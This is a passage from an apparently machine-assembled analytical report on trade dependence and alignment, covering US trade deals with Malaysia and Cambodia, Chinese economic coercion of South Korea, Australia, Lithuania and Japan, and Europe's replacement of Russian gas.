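Trade changed far too little to explain either Philippine reversal. Both followed a change of president, and the second also coincided with more dangerous confrontations at sea. The case is weaker evidence about the effects of heavy dependence, because exports to China were only 2 or 3% of the Philippine economy throughout. Marcos could also rely on an existing alliance with the United States, which Vietnam did not have.

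### American trade agreements that ask for alignment

The United States has also used its market to influence alignment. On 26 October 2025 it signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. The Malaysian text, in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), includes several commitments on economic security:

- If the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one.
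- Malaysia must align with all American export controls in force and keep its companies from supplying what American firms may not.
- It must cooperate in restricting its citizens' dealings with people and firms on American sanctions lists.
- If it signs a trade deal with another country that endangers essential American interests, and talks fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore its tariff of April 2025.

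Cambodia accepted similar terms. Both agreements could have drawn Malaysia and Cambodia into American economic measures against China, though neither required a military alliance. The first obligation in the Malaysian text refers to a "shared" security concern, so Malaysia could argue that it did not share the concern.

The tariff penalty for signing a forbidden trade deal was modest. Malaysia's rate could rise from 19% under the agreement to the April 2025 rate of 24%. On $20 billion of Malaysian goods, that would add $1 billion a year in duties, or about 0.2% of Malaysia's GDP. The agreement also left the United States free to impose new tariffs for other reasons, so Malaysia would have given up some control over its policy without securing its access to the American market.

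In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreements were meant to reduce, and Malaysia became less eager to proceed. Five opposition MPs sued over the agreement, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). In July the trade minister was still promising to consult parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Trade still grew, reaching 378.7 billion ringgit for January to September, 39.6% more than a year earlier, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026).

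The court's decision also applied to Cambodia's tariff. By then, the United States had also given Cambodia security benefits by lifting its arms embargo and agreeing to resume joint exercises. Cambodia had fought Thailand in 2025, and President Trump had helped arrange a ceasefire, so its move towards Washington had a security motive as well as a commercial one.

The United States then rebuilt its leverage under other trade laws. By late July it was charging Malaysia a 10% duty, and *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that this relatively low rate depended on promised reforms against forced labour. The unratified agreement had also asked for action on forced labour. In November, *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported that Washington was preparing further duties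 for individual countries. *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) lists Malaysia among 14 economies facing proposed rates of 15 to 35%. Malaysia is now asking for a 19% ceiling, the rate it was offered in October 2025 in return for the security commitments.

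## China's economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania

China rarely puts its political conditions for trade in writing, unlike the United States, which wrote such conditions into its trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. China usually restricts trade after a government has offended it, and often gives another reason, as it did with Philippine bananas in 2012. South Korea, Australia and Lithuania have all faced such restrictions since 2016. All three are military allies of the United States, so none depended on China for its safety.

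### South Korea and the THAAD missile defence system

In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced they would install THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, to defend against North Korea. The Chinese government objected partly because the system's radar might see into China and weaken its nuclear deterrent, as *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* explains.

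The South Korean conglomerate Lotte gave South Korea's government land for the THAAD missile-defence system in February 2017. By the first week of March, Chinese officials had closed 23 of Lotte's supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged fire-safety violations. By August they had closed 74 of the 112. They also told travel agencies orally to stop selling package tours to South Korea, and kept out Korean pop concerts, television programmes and new video games. The Chinese government denied responsibility and said that THAAD had angered the public.

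South Korea looked very exposed. According to UPI (2017), its exports to China in 2016 were worth $124 billion, or 25.1% of all its exports. That was about 8% of its GDP. But Chinese officials did not restrict most of this trade. South Korean exports to China rose by almost 15% in 2017, and exports of computer chips more than doubled.

The losses were mainly in tourism. About 4 million fewer Chinese tourists came in 2017, a drop of roughly half from the year before. The Bank of Korea estimated that each would have added $1,300 to GDP, a total of $5.2 billion, as Xu (2017) reports in *South Korea's GDP Drops as Spat With China Over THAAD Dampens Tourism*. For the whole dispute, the bank estimated a loss of 0.4 percentage points of growth, according to CGTN's *S. Korean businesses look to recover from Chinese THAAD boycott* (2017). The Hyundai Research Institute put the loss from tourism at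 $15.6 billion, but it counted revenue. When a tourist buys an Italian handbag in a Seoul duty-free shop, the whole price is revenue, but only the shop's margin adds to South Korea's GDP.

On 30 October 2017 South Korea declared the "three noes": no additional THAAD batteries, no part in an American regional missile defence system, and no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. South Korea and China agreed the next day to restore normal relations. South Korea kept the THAAD battery it already had. Its new president, Moon Jae-in, wanted China's help with North Korea and had no plans to do any of the three things he ruled out.

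Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, didn't consider the three noes binding. In August 2023 he met the American and Japanese leaders at Camp David, where they agreed to hold yearly military exercises and consult one another in a crisis. In Pew Research Center polls, 61% of South Koreans had a favourable view of China in 2015, 34% in early 2017 and 19% in 2022. The pandemic and other quarrels probably contributed to the fall after 2017.

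### Australia and nine export goods

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Its relations with China were already poor, partly because it had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network in 2018. In May 2020 China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, and later duties of up to 218% on wine. It also restricted imports of Australian coal, copper ore, cotton, timber, lobster, beef and hay, mostly without announcing a ban.

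Australia sold about A$23 billion of these goods to China a year, and coal made up more than half of that, according to *Economic coercion by China*. These sales were only about 1% of Australia's GDP, while all its goods exports to China were between 7 and 8%.

In *Standing up to Chinese economic coercion*, Adams and Wickes estimated Australia's losses by assuming that it would have kept its share of China's imports without the restrictions. On this assumption, gross losses rose from about A$3 billion in 2020 to A$25 billion the next year and A$31 billion the year after. After subtracting the extra sales that Australian exporters made elsewhere, and valuing everything at pre-restriction prices, they put the 2022 net loss at about A$11 billion, or roughly 0.5% of GDP.

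Coal made up most of the net loss. Between 2019 and 2022, Australia's coal exports to China fell by about 93 million tonnes, which had been worth A$13.7 billion, while its exports to other countries rose by about 35 million tonnes. At the 2019 price of A$165 a tonne, the extra sales were worth about A$5.8 billion, leaving a net loss of about A$7.9 billion. Floods that disrupted Australian mines in 2022 may have caused some of this loss.

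Few Australians noticed a loss, because the average price of coal sold outside China had risen to A$418 a tonne by 2022. Australia's revenue from those sales nearly tripled. Adams and Wickes therefore conclude that Australia avoided worse damage mainly because it was lucky with prices. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives more weight to exporters' success in finding other markets, and cites the government's Productivity Commission, which found that the effect on the whole economy was tiny. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because lost export revenue overstates the damage to an economy when workers and land can move to other uses.

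Australia conceded very little. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of fourteen complaints, which included the Huawei decision and laws against foreign interference. Australia didn't reverse either. The Labor government elected in May 2022 spoke more gently about China, and suspended Australia's complaints about barley and wine at the World Trade Organization (WTO) while China reviewed its duties. China had let coal back in by early 2023. It removed the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, and let lobster back in at the end of 2024.

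In September 2021, while most of the restrictions were in force, Australia announced AUKUS, an agreement with Britain and the United States that would give it nuclear-powered submarines. The Labor government kept the agreement. This was balancing, by arming and by working more closely with allies. Australian governments were already worried about China's growing navy before 2020, so the trade restrictions probably didn't cause AUKUS, but they didn't prevent it.

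The Lowy Institute's annual poll suggests that the restrictions hardened Australian opinion that had already turned against China. The share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly in the world fell from 52% in 2018 to 23% in March 2020, before the first restrictions, and then to 12% in 2022. The share who saw China as more of a security threat than an economic partner rose from 41% in 2020 to 63% in 2021.

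### Why some goods found other buyers

When China stopped buying Australian barley, Chinese brewers and farmers had to buy similar barley from France, Canada and other suppliers. Those suppliers then had less to sell to their usual customers, who could turn to Australia. An exporter that changes customers in this way loses the difference between the old and new prices, plus any extra freight. Australian barley and cotton growers lost the higher prices that Chinese buyers had paid, but they still sold their crops.

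Wine is harder to redirect because drinkers choose it by brand and country, and a winery may need years to become known in a new market. Lobster was a more extreme case, with about 96% of Australia's exports going to China in 2019. In 2022 Australia exported much less lobster, and sent 43% of it to Hong Kong and 31% to Taiwan. Traders apparently resold much of this in mainland China through unofficial channels. The Australia-China Relations Institute's *Australia's export exposure to China* points out that this worked only as long as Chinese officials ignored it. Australia's lobster trade would look far less dependent on one market by Hirschman's index of concentration, although many of the final customers were the same people.

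China didn't restrict iron ore, Australia's largest export. Australia supplied about 60% of China's imports of it, and no other country had enough to spare, so a ban would have hurt Chinese steel mills as well as Australian mines. Chinese factories also couldn't easily replace South Korean chips. *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* explains this with exit costs, the losses each side takes when it has to find another partner or do without. China restricted trade where its own exit costs were low and the other side's were high. Chinese tourists who couldn't join package tours to Seoul could go to Bangkok, but Seoul's hotels couldn't quickly replace them.

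A country's total exports to a dominant power can therefore greatly exaggerate that power's leverage, since the largest exports are often large because the buyer needs them. China's need for Australian iron ore may not protect Australia indefinitely, because China is trying to develop other sources, including the huge Simandou mine in Guinea, which began exporting in late 2025. Adams and Wickes describe a plausible future in which Australia still sells China a lot of ore, but at lower prices and with a smaller share of the market.

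### Lithuania and the Taiwanese office

In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. Similar offices elsewhere in Europe use the name "Taipei", which doesn't suggest that Taiwan is a state. China replaced its ambassador with a lower-ranking diplomat. Lithuanian companies then found that their country no longer appeared in China's customs system, according to the South China Morning Post article *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania*. Lithuanian shipments to China in late 2021 were about 91% lower than a year earlier, according to TRT World.

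Lithuania had been sending China only about 1% of its exports, worth around 0.6% of its GDP. The greater danger came from China's restrictions on imports from multinational companies that used Lithuanian parts, which the European Commission describes in *WT/DS610*. Suppose a German company sells €500 million of machinery a year in China, and the machines contain €2 million of Lithuanian lasers. The company would rather find another laser supplier than risk its Chinese sales. Clayton and colleagues modelled this kind of joint threat, which would not have appeared in Lithuania's own trade figures.

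The European Union brought a WTO case against China in January 2022, and the dispute encouraged the EU to adopt a law for retaliating against economic coercion. But the European Commission's lawyers had trouble proving that China had imposed unannounced restrictions, according to LRT's *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case* (2025). The EU suspended the case twice and ended it on 1 December 2025, saying that the relevant trade had resumed and that it had met its main objectives, the Third World Network reports. Lithuania's foreign ministry didn't object, but noted that China was still restricting five categories of exports and had sanctions on two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*.

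By then Lithuania had a new government that wanted better relations with China. In February 2026 Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė said that Lithuania had "jumped in front of a train and lost" (LRT, *Lithuanian PM says Vilnius 'jumped in front of a train'*, 2026). She objected to the office's name and to the lack of coordination with the EU and the United States, not to the office itself. In June the country's leaders set a six-month target for normalising relations (Samoškaitė, *Why Lithuania's China reset may be harder than for other countries*, 2026).

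On 24 September Lithuanian diplomats gave the head of the Taiwanese office in Vilnius a document asking for a new name for the office by 1 October. In return they offered an investment agreement, tax talks and possibly a special envoy for Taiwan (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office*, 2026). Taiwan refused. The leader of the Lithuanian conservatives said a change would let China claim another diplomatic victory (Daily Baltic, *Taiwanese office in Vilnius says it will not change its name*, 2026). On 1 December the president's chief foreign policy adviser repeated that Lithuania wanted to rename the office but not close it (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026). The president and the new prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, had discussed acting without Taiwan's consent.

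The Lithuanian public didn't rally behind its government as strongly as the backlash theory predicts. In a December 2021 poll for the foreign ministry, 60% of respondents viewed Lithuania's China policy negatively and 13% positively. Lithuania's military alignment didn't change during the dispute. The country fears Russia far more than China, and has kept increasing its defence spending and relying on NATO.

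### What the three governments gave up

The figures below are rough and measure different kinds of loss. South Korea's figure is lost GDP, Australia's is lost export revenue, and Lithuania's is the most it could have lost in direct sales to China, excluding lost orders from European companies.

| | All goods exports to China before the dispute, % of GDP | Yearly loss, % of GDP | What the government conceded |
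|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 0.4 | Promised limits on future missile defence and alliances |
| Australia | 7–8 | 0.5 | Suspended its WTO complaints while China reviewed its duties |
| Lithuania | 0.6 | At most 0.6 | Asked Taiwan to rename its office |

Lithuania traded least with China, but it is the only one of the three that has tried to undo the act that offended China. How much each country would have had to give up seems to explain this better than trade does. Renaming the Taiwanese office in Vilnius wouldn't make Lithuania any less safe, and the office had brought only modest Taiwanese investment. South Korea would have had to give up a defence against North Korean missiles, and Australia would have had to repeal laws that both its main parties supported. A loss of half a percent of GDP might be enough to make a government rename an office, but not to make it give up missile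 defence or repeal such laws.

### Whether coercion backfires or deters

Critics argue that Chinese coercion defeats its own purpose. South Koreans and Australians came to dislike and distrust China, and their governments moved closer to the United States. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which foreign pressure on a country works through its own firms and citizens until the government detects it, identifies the source and starts to push back. This could help explain why China so often denies that it is punishing anyone. But the model doesn't use data from real disputes, and Lithuania fits it badly. The Lithuanian government knew almost immediately who was blocking the country's exports and resisted for several years, but a later government still tried to give China much of what it wanted.

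The best reply to the backlash argument is that punished states are a misleading sample. Suppose twenty governments want to do something China opposes, and fear of losing trade stops fifteen. The other five go ahead, China punishes them, and one backs down. Coercion has then stopped sixteen of the twenty, or 80%, but anyone who looks only at the five punished states would conclude that it works 20% of the time. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026) makes this kind of argument, describing China's recent export restrictions as a warning to every country that might support Taiwan more openly.

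The argument that economic coercion works by deterring governments from acting is sound in principle, but it can be used to explain away any visible failure. To support it, researchers need evidence that governments dropped plans for fear of losing trade. South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol may be an example. He promised during his 2022 election campaign to buy another THAAD battery but never did, though South Korea was also developing its own interceptors, which may have been the reason. In 2014 Norway's leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama while they were trying to repair relations with China, which had been damaged when a Chinese dissident won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. No other EU country has copied the name of Lithuania's Taiwanese office, but this is weaker evidence because none had used the name before the dispute either.

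Most of these possible successes involve symbolic acts. Fear of Chinese trade restrictions seems much less effective at stopping countries from arming or strengthening alliances. Japan had seen what happened to South Korea and Australia, but in December 2022 it still announced that it would raise defence spending to 2% of GDP. The Philippines opened four more bases to American forces a few months later.

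### The dispute with Japan since November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law could allow its forces to fight. China told its citizens not to visit Japan and again banned imports of Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it also banned exports to Japan of any civilian product that could strengthen the Japanese military, including rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets.

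Chinese visitors spent about ¥2 trillion in Japan in 2025 and made up 21% of all foreign visitors. In July 2026, 56% fewer came than a year earlier. But total spending by foreign visitors rose 1.3% in the first half of the year, according to the Lowy Institute's *How Japan stepped past China's tourist trap* (2026). The average American visitor spends ¥341,383 and the average Chinese visitor ¥246,154, so 72 extra Americans make up for the loss of 100 Chinese. A weak yen helped attract Americans. Some businesses still suffered, and the average hotel room in Osaka cost 19% less in June than a year earlier. South Korea was in a worse position in 2017 because Chinese tourists made up almost half of its visitors.

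The mineral restrictions are harder to escape. Japan reduced its reliance on China after a cutoff in 2010, but China still supplied 63% of its rare earth metal imports in 2024, according to CSIS. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, as Johnson and Yoshida (2026) report in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*. The Nomura Research Institute estimated in January that a full year-long rare-earth cutoff would cost Japan about $17 billion in lost production, according to The New York Times' *China’s Threat to Block Rare Earths Has Put Japan on High Alert*. That is about 0.4% of Japan's GDP, close to the losses of South Korea and Australia. But jet engines and guided missiles also need rare earths, so a long shortage could make it harder for Japan to arm. In the earlier disputes, China mainly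 refused to buy from its targets, which cost them money but did not restrict their military supplies.

Takaichi hasn't withdrawn her remarks, and she won a landslide election in February 2026. She was already popular before the dispute, so the result doesn't prove that Chinese pressure helped her, but it suggests that the pressure hadn't done her much harm. Graham Fletcher, a former Australian ambassador to China, argues in the Lowy Institute's *When it comes to Japan, China finds it hard to think straight* that Beijing also wants to weaken Japan's military build-up and may be waiting for her to leave office. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, she and President Xi Jinping shook hands but held no talks.

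Japanese companies are staying in China. In an October survey cited by Johnson and Yoshida, 49% planned to keep their operations there unchanged, up from 39% a year earlier. Exporters therefore still have a strong interest in good relations, but they seem to have less influence over policy. In *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (Ganglani, 2026), Jeff Kingston, a historian of modern Japan, says that both countries now see the relationship more in terms of security and that business leaders matter less than they used to.

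## Europe's dependence on Russian gas and its rapid end

When China punished South Korea and Australia, it left most of its trade with them alone. Russia went much further in 2022. It stopped most of its gas deliveries to the European Union while EU governments were arming Ukraine, and they kept sending weapons. Few cases test Hirschman's influence effect so directly, because the supplier carried out the cutoff and Europeans needed the gas to heat homes and run factories. But the case is weak evidence about what small states can do. Russia was the region's dominant military power and the EU's main gas supplier, but the EU's economy was nearly ten times as large as Russia's, so Europe could pay for alternatives that a poor country couldn't.

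### Why pipeline gas binds more than oil

From 2010 to 2021 Russia supplied 35 to 45% of the EU's gas, according to ACER (2026), the EU's agency of energy regulators. Germany relied on Russia more. It got about 55% of its gas and roughly 30% of all its energy from Russia, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023).

Germany also bought a third of its oil from Russia, but most traded oil travels by ship, and a refinery near a port can order a cargo from another country within weeks. Gas needs either a pipeline, which takes years to build, or a terminal that can receive liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it becomes liquid. Germany had no such terminal in early 2022.

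Russia depended on the trade too, because the western Siberian fields that supplied Europe had no pipeline to China and Russia couldn't sell most of that gas to anyone else. German politicians had long taken this mutual dependence as a guarantee that Russia would keep delivering. But Russia could bear its losses for longer than Europe could go without heating in winter, and in the first months of the cuts higher prices made up for much of the lost volume. Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, later reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

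### German policy before the invasion

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The sanctions the EU adopted that summer restricted Russian banks' borrowing, the arms trade and exports of oil technology, but did not cover gas. German companies argued against sanctions, and the head of Siemens visited Vladimir Putin about a week after the annexation. Chancellor Angela Merkel backed the sanctions anyway.

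The companies that profited from Russian gas, a domestic constituency like Finland's exporters, had more success in influencing energy policy. In September 2015 the chemical company BASF completed a swap that gave Gazprom full control of Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, in return for stakes in Siberian gas fields. That same month Gazprom and five European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea that would carry gas to Germany without crossing Ukraine. Both sides would then rely less on Ukraine for transit. Poland and the Baltic states objected, but for years the German government described the pipeline as a commercial project. Moll and colleagues cite a 2023 book that attributes Germany's dependence to industrial lobbying, naivety and corruption.

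Dependence on Russian gas explains why Germany protected the gas trade after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 better than it explains how much European countries spent on defence. In 2021, Poland bought about half its gas from Russia and spent more than 2% of GDP on defence, while Spain bought about a tenth of its gas from Russia and spent about 1%. Poland was much closer to the danger, and it had also prepared alternatives to Russian gas by building an LNG terminal and starting a pipeline link to Norway.

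### The cuts of 2021 and 2022

Russia began withholding gas before the war. In the summer of 2021 Gazprom kept the storage sites it controlled almost empty and gradually cut pipeline deliveries to Europe by almost 20%. The price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to nearly €150 in December. According to Moll and colleagues, commentators offered various technical and commercial explanations, and few people saw the matter as urgent.

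Germany halted approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion. On 31 March Putin decreed that buyers had to pay for gas in roubles, contrary to their contracts. EU officials were reluctant to give companies clear instructions, probably because they feared losing the gas, and many buyers found ways to comply. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Russia cut them off in April. Finland also refused, and lost its Russian gas in May, three days after it applied to join NATO.

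| | Russian gas | German military policy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia delivers what its contracts require | Germany promises Ukraine anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles and announces €100 billion for its own forces |
| April | Russia cuts off Poland and Bulgaria | Parliament backs sending heavy weapons |
| June | Nord Stream 1 falls to 40% of capacity | First German howitzers reach Ukraine |
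| July | Nord Stream 1 falls to about 20% | First anti-aircraft tanks arrive |
| August–October | Nord Stream 1 stops on 31 August | First modern air-defence system arrives |
| January 2023 | No direct pipeline deliveries to Germany | Germany approves sending Leopard 2 tanks |

European gas prices peaked in late August 2022 at about €340 per megawatt-hour, around seventeen times their level at the start of 2021. Germany sent Ukraine heavier weapons as Russian gas deliveries came to an end.

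Fear of a cutoff affected German policy before the cutoff came. The government refused to ban Russian gas because it expected an economic catastrophe. Many observers thought the same fear had also made it slower to help Ukraine, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Chancellor Olaf Scholz hesitated over tanks until the United States agreed to send some of its own in January 2023, and he kept refusing to send long-range Taurus missiles afterward. Germany was no longer getting gas through Nord Stream by then, so worry about a wider war with Russia better explains his caution.

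Russia also used up its leverage by carrying out its threat to cut gas deliveries. It could still promise to resume them, and it offered to open Nord Stream 2 instead. On 26 September, explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two in Nord Stream 2, which left Russia with much less to offer.

### The economists' forecast and industry's warnings

On 7 March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues published *What if?*, which estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. According to the Kiel Institute's summary, *What if Germany is cut off from Russian energy?*, the estimate assumed that Germany could replace some Russian gas but would still be short of about 30% of its usual supply.

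The forecast rested on how easily the economy could replace gas with other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.1, a 10% rise in the price of gas relative to other inputs makes users cut gas by about 1% relative to those inputs. In the simplest version of the model, output Y depends on gas G and on everything else X:

Y = [α^(1/σ) · G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

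Here α is the share of spending on gas, about 1%. Moll and colleagues report the losses from a 20% shortage for three of the elasticities below, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

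The forecasters also used a much larger model, with 40 countries and 30 industries, to check whether the effects of a gas shortage would spread from glass to bottles to medicines. In the model, they mostly didn't, because a German company that can't buy German glass can import it.

Industry leaders thought Russian gas could hardly be replaced. BASF's chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War, and the head of an industry-funded institute said unemployment could rise by up to three million. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models. *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs 2022) estimated a loss of 3.2 to 8% of GDP, and two studies paid for by a trade union federation and a business association gave estimates as high as 12%.

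The table shows why the pessimists' view was plausible. With a 30% shortage, lowering the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a mild recession into a disaster, and nobody had measured the elasticity precisely for a shock this large. The factory managers may also have been right about their own machines, but an economy can adjust in ways that a single factory can't, because customers can switch to products that take less gas to make or import the gas-intensive ones.

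Germany's GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues concluded that the forecast by Bachmann and colleagues had held up, though two of the three had helped write it. The forecast compared GDP without Russian gas to GDP with it, so growth alone doesn't show whether it was right. Before the invasion, forecasters had expected growth of around 4% in 2022 as the pandemic faded. The shortfall of about two percentage points had several causes, but it is within the range Bachmann and colleagues gave and far below 12%.

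The actual cutoff was also gentler than the one Moll and colleagues had studied, since Russia kept delivering through the spring and Germany stored some of the gas. They calculated that if deliveries had ended in March 2022, German stores would have been about 25% full at the end of the next winter instead of 65%. They concluded that the government had overestimated its dependence, and called the delay in imposing sanctions "a major missed opportunity". The calculation assumes that Germany could still have bought as much gas from other suppliers. If the whole EU had lost Russian gas in March, its members would have been competing for the same tankers several months earlier.

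Industry's warnings therefore probably gave Russia more influence than the gas itself did. Governments respond to the losses they expect, and the companies ministers consulted had good reason to exaggerate those losses.

### How Germany replaced the gas

The table compares the period from July 2022 through March 2023 with the same months of the previous three years. All figures are percentages of Germany's earlier gas consumption.

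| | Change |
|---|---|
| Gas from Russia | −41 |
| Extra gas from Norway | +16 |
| Extra LNG, mostly through neighbouring countries | +13 |
| Extra gas from other sources | +4 |
| Gas saved through lower consumption | +20 |
| Extra gas put into storage | −10 |

New supplies replaced about three-fifths of the Russian gas Germany lost, and lower consumption made up the rest. Industry used 26% less gas, and households and small businesses used 17% less. Germany's own LNG terminals contributed little in the winter of 2022–23 because the first opened only in December. Most of the LNG came through terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and an 18% drop in gas use across the EU freed more gas for Germany.

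BASF itself cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site and compensated by making more in other countries, including the United States, where gas was much cheaper.

Government aid also helped. EU governments set aside well over €500 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices, and Germany announced a fund of up to €200 billion, though it spent less than half. Germany designed its main gas subsidy to keep the incentive to use less gas. Suppose a family normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising its annual bill from €500 to €2,500. The state paid the family the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past consumption, or €1,040. The family received this sum however much gas it used, so using 1,000 kilowatt-hours less still cut its bill by €250, compared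 with €120 under a simple price cap of 12 cents.

Europe had both good and bad luck. The winter was mild, and China bought less LNG than usual because pandemic restrictions had slowed its economy. But many French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought reduced hydropower, so Germany saved hardly any gas in electricity generation. Russia stopped Nord Stream 1 at the end of August, when Germany had already filled most of its storage. Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so a complete cutoff in January 2022, when stores were low, would have been much more dangerous.

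The adjustment was still expensive. Output in Germany's energy-intensive industries, which made up about 16% of its industrial production, fell by nearly 20%, so the direct loss was around 3% of industrial output. German workers suffered their largest fall in real wages since at least 1950. Germany's GDP shrank in 2023 and 2024, partly because energy remained expensive, though Chinese competition and higher interest rates also hurt its manufacturers.

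### Hungary and Slovakia

Hungary had signed a fifteen-year contract with Gazprom in September 2021 and kept buying gas through the TurkStream pipeline, which reaches the Balkans through Turkey. Under Viktor Orbán, it refused to let weapons cross its border into Ukraine and repeatedly delayed EU aid to Ukraine. This looks like the influence effect, because Hungary has no coast and few other gas suppliers.

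But its neighbours were in a similar position and behaved differently. Czechia, also landlocked, had bought nearly all its gas from Russia before the war, yet it was one of the first countries to send Ukraine tanks. Slovakia had bought about 85% of its gas from Russia, but it gave Ukraine an air-defence system in 2022 and fighter aircraft in 2023. Its policy changed only after Robert Fico returned to power in October 2023 and stopped donating weapons from the army's stocks, though Slovakia hadn't become more dependent on Russian gas. As in the Philippines, who governed affected policy more than how much the country traded.

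Dependence explains the two countries' energy policy more convincingly. Both opposed the EU's plan to ban Russian gas. Either could have vetoed a sanction, but the EU passed the ban as a trade law, which doesn't need unanimity. In October 2026 Hungary and Slovakia joined Czechia and Poland in asking for easier terms, as Euronews' *Visegrad Four urge Brussels to ease Russian energy phase-out rules* (2026) reports. Hungary has since accepted the ban. In December István Kapitány, economy minister in the government that replaced Orbán's, said the country was preparing to stop importing Russian gas by November 2027, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hungary plans to end Russian gas imports by November 2027* (2026). He gave no date for oil.

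### The ban on Russian gas

The EU adopted the law on 26 January 2026. The dates below come from ACER and the European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports*.

| Date | What the EU bans |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | Imports under new contracts |
| 25 April 2026 | LNG under existing short-term contracts |
| 17 June 2026 | Pipeline gas under existing short-term contracts |
| 1 January 2027 | LNG under long-term contracts |
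| 30 September 2027 | Pipeline gas under long-term contracts, or 1 November at the latest if a country might not fill its storage |

Russia still supplied about 12% of the EU's gas between January and May 2026. Imports of Russian pipeline gas were 7% higher than a year earlier and imports of Russian LNG were 11% higher, partly because buyers wanted deliveries before the bans took effect. The LNG arrives in Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Governments that supported Ukraine were still letting in Russian gas four years after the invasion, which suggests they found it easier to send weapons than to give up the last of the trade.

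### The new reliance on American gas

The United States supplied 58% of the EU's LNG in 2025, equal to about a quarter of all the gas the EU used, according to ACER's *Analysis of the European LNG market developments* (2026). American LNG is easier to replace than Russian pipeline gas in one respect, since a terminal can take cargoes from any exporter, but this helps only if other exporters have gas to spare.

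War between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026. Almost 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas had passed through it, according to the International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). From March to June, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates shipped 35 billion cubic metres less than a year earlier, and other producers made up about three-quarters of the shortfall. The strait hadn't fully reopened by late August, and Qatar had shipped only 18 cargoes since March, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to The Insider's *Europe risks entering winter with half-empty storage facilities* (2026).

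Asian buyers outbid Europeans for American gas, and Europe's share of American LNG exports fell from 67% in March–July 2025 to 51% in the same months of 2026. Sellers could earn more in Asia, so no American official had to order the shift. By late August, European gas cost about twice as much as a year earlier, and EU gas storage was 63% full, compared with a five-year average of 81%. Europe then entered the winter with its lowest reserves since 2013, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Europe Entering Winter with Lowest Gas Reserves Since 2013* (2026).

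The US government also has ways to use this dependence. In July 2025 the EU promised to buy $750 billion of American energy over three years as part of a deal to limit American tariffs. The US government approves LNG export projects, and in 2024 it paused new approvals for domestic reasons. It hasn't threatened to cut Europe off, but a threat would put more pressure on Europe in a year when Qatar can't deliver its gas.

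The EU's ban on Russian LNG under long-term contracts takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the middle of this winter. If a country declares an emergency, the European Commission can suspend the ban for up to four weeks. The EU imported 6.9 billion cubic metres of Russian LNG in the first quarter of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *EU imports of Russian gas at highest level since 2022 in Q1*. At that rate, a four-week suspension would bring in only about 2 billion cubic metres.

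## What statistical studies find about trade and alignment

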